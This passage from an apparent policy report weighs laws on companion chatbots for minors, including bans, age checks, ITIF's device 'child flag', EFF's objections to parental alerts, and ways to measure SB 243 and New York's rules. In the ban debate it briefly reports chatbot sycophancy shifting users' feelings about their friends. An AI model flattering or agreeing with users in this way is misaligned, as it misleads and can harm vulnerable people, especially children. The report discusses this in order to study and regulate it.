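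Congress could also undo the state laws. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The effect on children would depend on whether the final federal duty protects them more or less than the state laws it replaces.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened its inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It used a power that lets it demand information without accusing a company of breaking the law, so receiving a demand isn't evidence of wrongdoing. The article *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* described the inquiry as ongoing in early 2026. If the FTC publishes the companies' answers, they could supply much of the missing data on ages and alerts.

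Other countries have mostly applied broader laws. Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika from processing Italian users' data in 2023 and fined its developer €5 million in 2025, partly because Replika had no effective age check. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material away from minors.

### Bans or targeted safeguards

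Supporters of a ban can point to the test results, which show that guardrails on companion apps often fail. A safeguard that depends on a chatbot recognizing danger will miss some children, while a ban needs only a working age check. Hawley calls his bill "very modest" because it would still let companies offer minors chatbots for learning and leisure.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that bans cut children off from useful tools and that universal age checks force companies to collect more personal information. Ambrose wrote the paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. ITIF prefers parental controls, specific safeguards for conversations about suicide, and a "child flag" that parents can set once on a device. Apps with age-restricted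 content would have to check for the flag and block any child whose device has it.

The flag protects privacy well because adults don't have to prove anything. Its weakness is that parents have to turn it on. The children most at risk may include those whose parents don't know the setting exists, and the Raines had no idea their son was confiding in ChatGPT.

ITIF also opposes legal time limits and warns against making sycophancy a scapegoat. Its objection to time limits has some merit, because no trial has shown that two hours a day is safer than three. The case against regulating sycophancy is weaker, because in experiments a chatbot's agreement changed how people felt about their friends, and companies can measure and reduce sycophancy.

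Privacy groups object to mandatory parental controls as well as age checks. The CHATBOT Act, a separate Senate bill, is built around parental controls. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls it a "one-size-fits-all mandate" in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. Parental oversight depends on the parent being safe to tell. A teenager who asks a chatbot about a violent father, or about being gay in a hostile home, could be worse off if an alert goes to that parent. California does not require an alert that would risk serious harm to the child, but the company has to guess the risk from the chat.

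Another objection concerns free speech. Civil liberties groups say the GUARD Act's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. If it does, New York's ban on replies presented as the chatbot's personal opinions looks more vulnerable than California's limits on notifications, because the ban restricts what the chatbot can express.

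The strongest objection to a ban is that it would take chatbots away from isolated teenagers without giving them a friend. Some of them have nobody else to talk to at night, and some use a character to rehearse conversations they are afraid to have. Users have also been distressed when companies suddenly withdrew a companion. But nobody has shown in a trial that companion chatbots help isolated minors.

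A ban would be easier to defend if most of these teenagers turned to people or safer chatbots than if they moved to apps with no age check. For now, the evidence for banning sexual and romantic role-play with minors is much stronger than for banning every supportive conversation. A company that cuts teenagers off should give them notice, a way to save their chats and a person to contact.

### Measuring what a law changes

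The first official data will come from SB 243. From July 2027, companies must file a yearly report with California's Office of Suicide Prevention that includes how often they referred users to crisis services, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. If referrals rise, the chatbots may be detecting more of the users in danger, more users may be in danger, or the filters may be producing more false alarms. The reports would be more useful if companies added the number of users, the results of a clinical check on a random sample of chats, and what the chatbot wrote after each referral.

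Independent testers could learn more from New York, where the new rules all start on January 1, 2027. They could run conversations with the same simulated 14-year-olds from New York and from Pennsylvania, before and after that date. If, for example, the share of conversations with a prohibited reply fell from 40% to 20% in New York and from 40% to 35% in Pennsylvania, the law would probably account for about 15 points of the 20-point drop in New York, and general improvements in the product for the other five.

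If the rate falls to 20% in both states, the law may have had no effect, or the company may have changed its chatbot nationwide to comply. The company's release notes and internal plans would help show which. Testers also need to check that ordinary help hasn't become worse, for example by having a simulated teenager ask for advice about a bully. They have to collect the first set of replies before January 1, because they can't reliably recreate the old product afterward.
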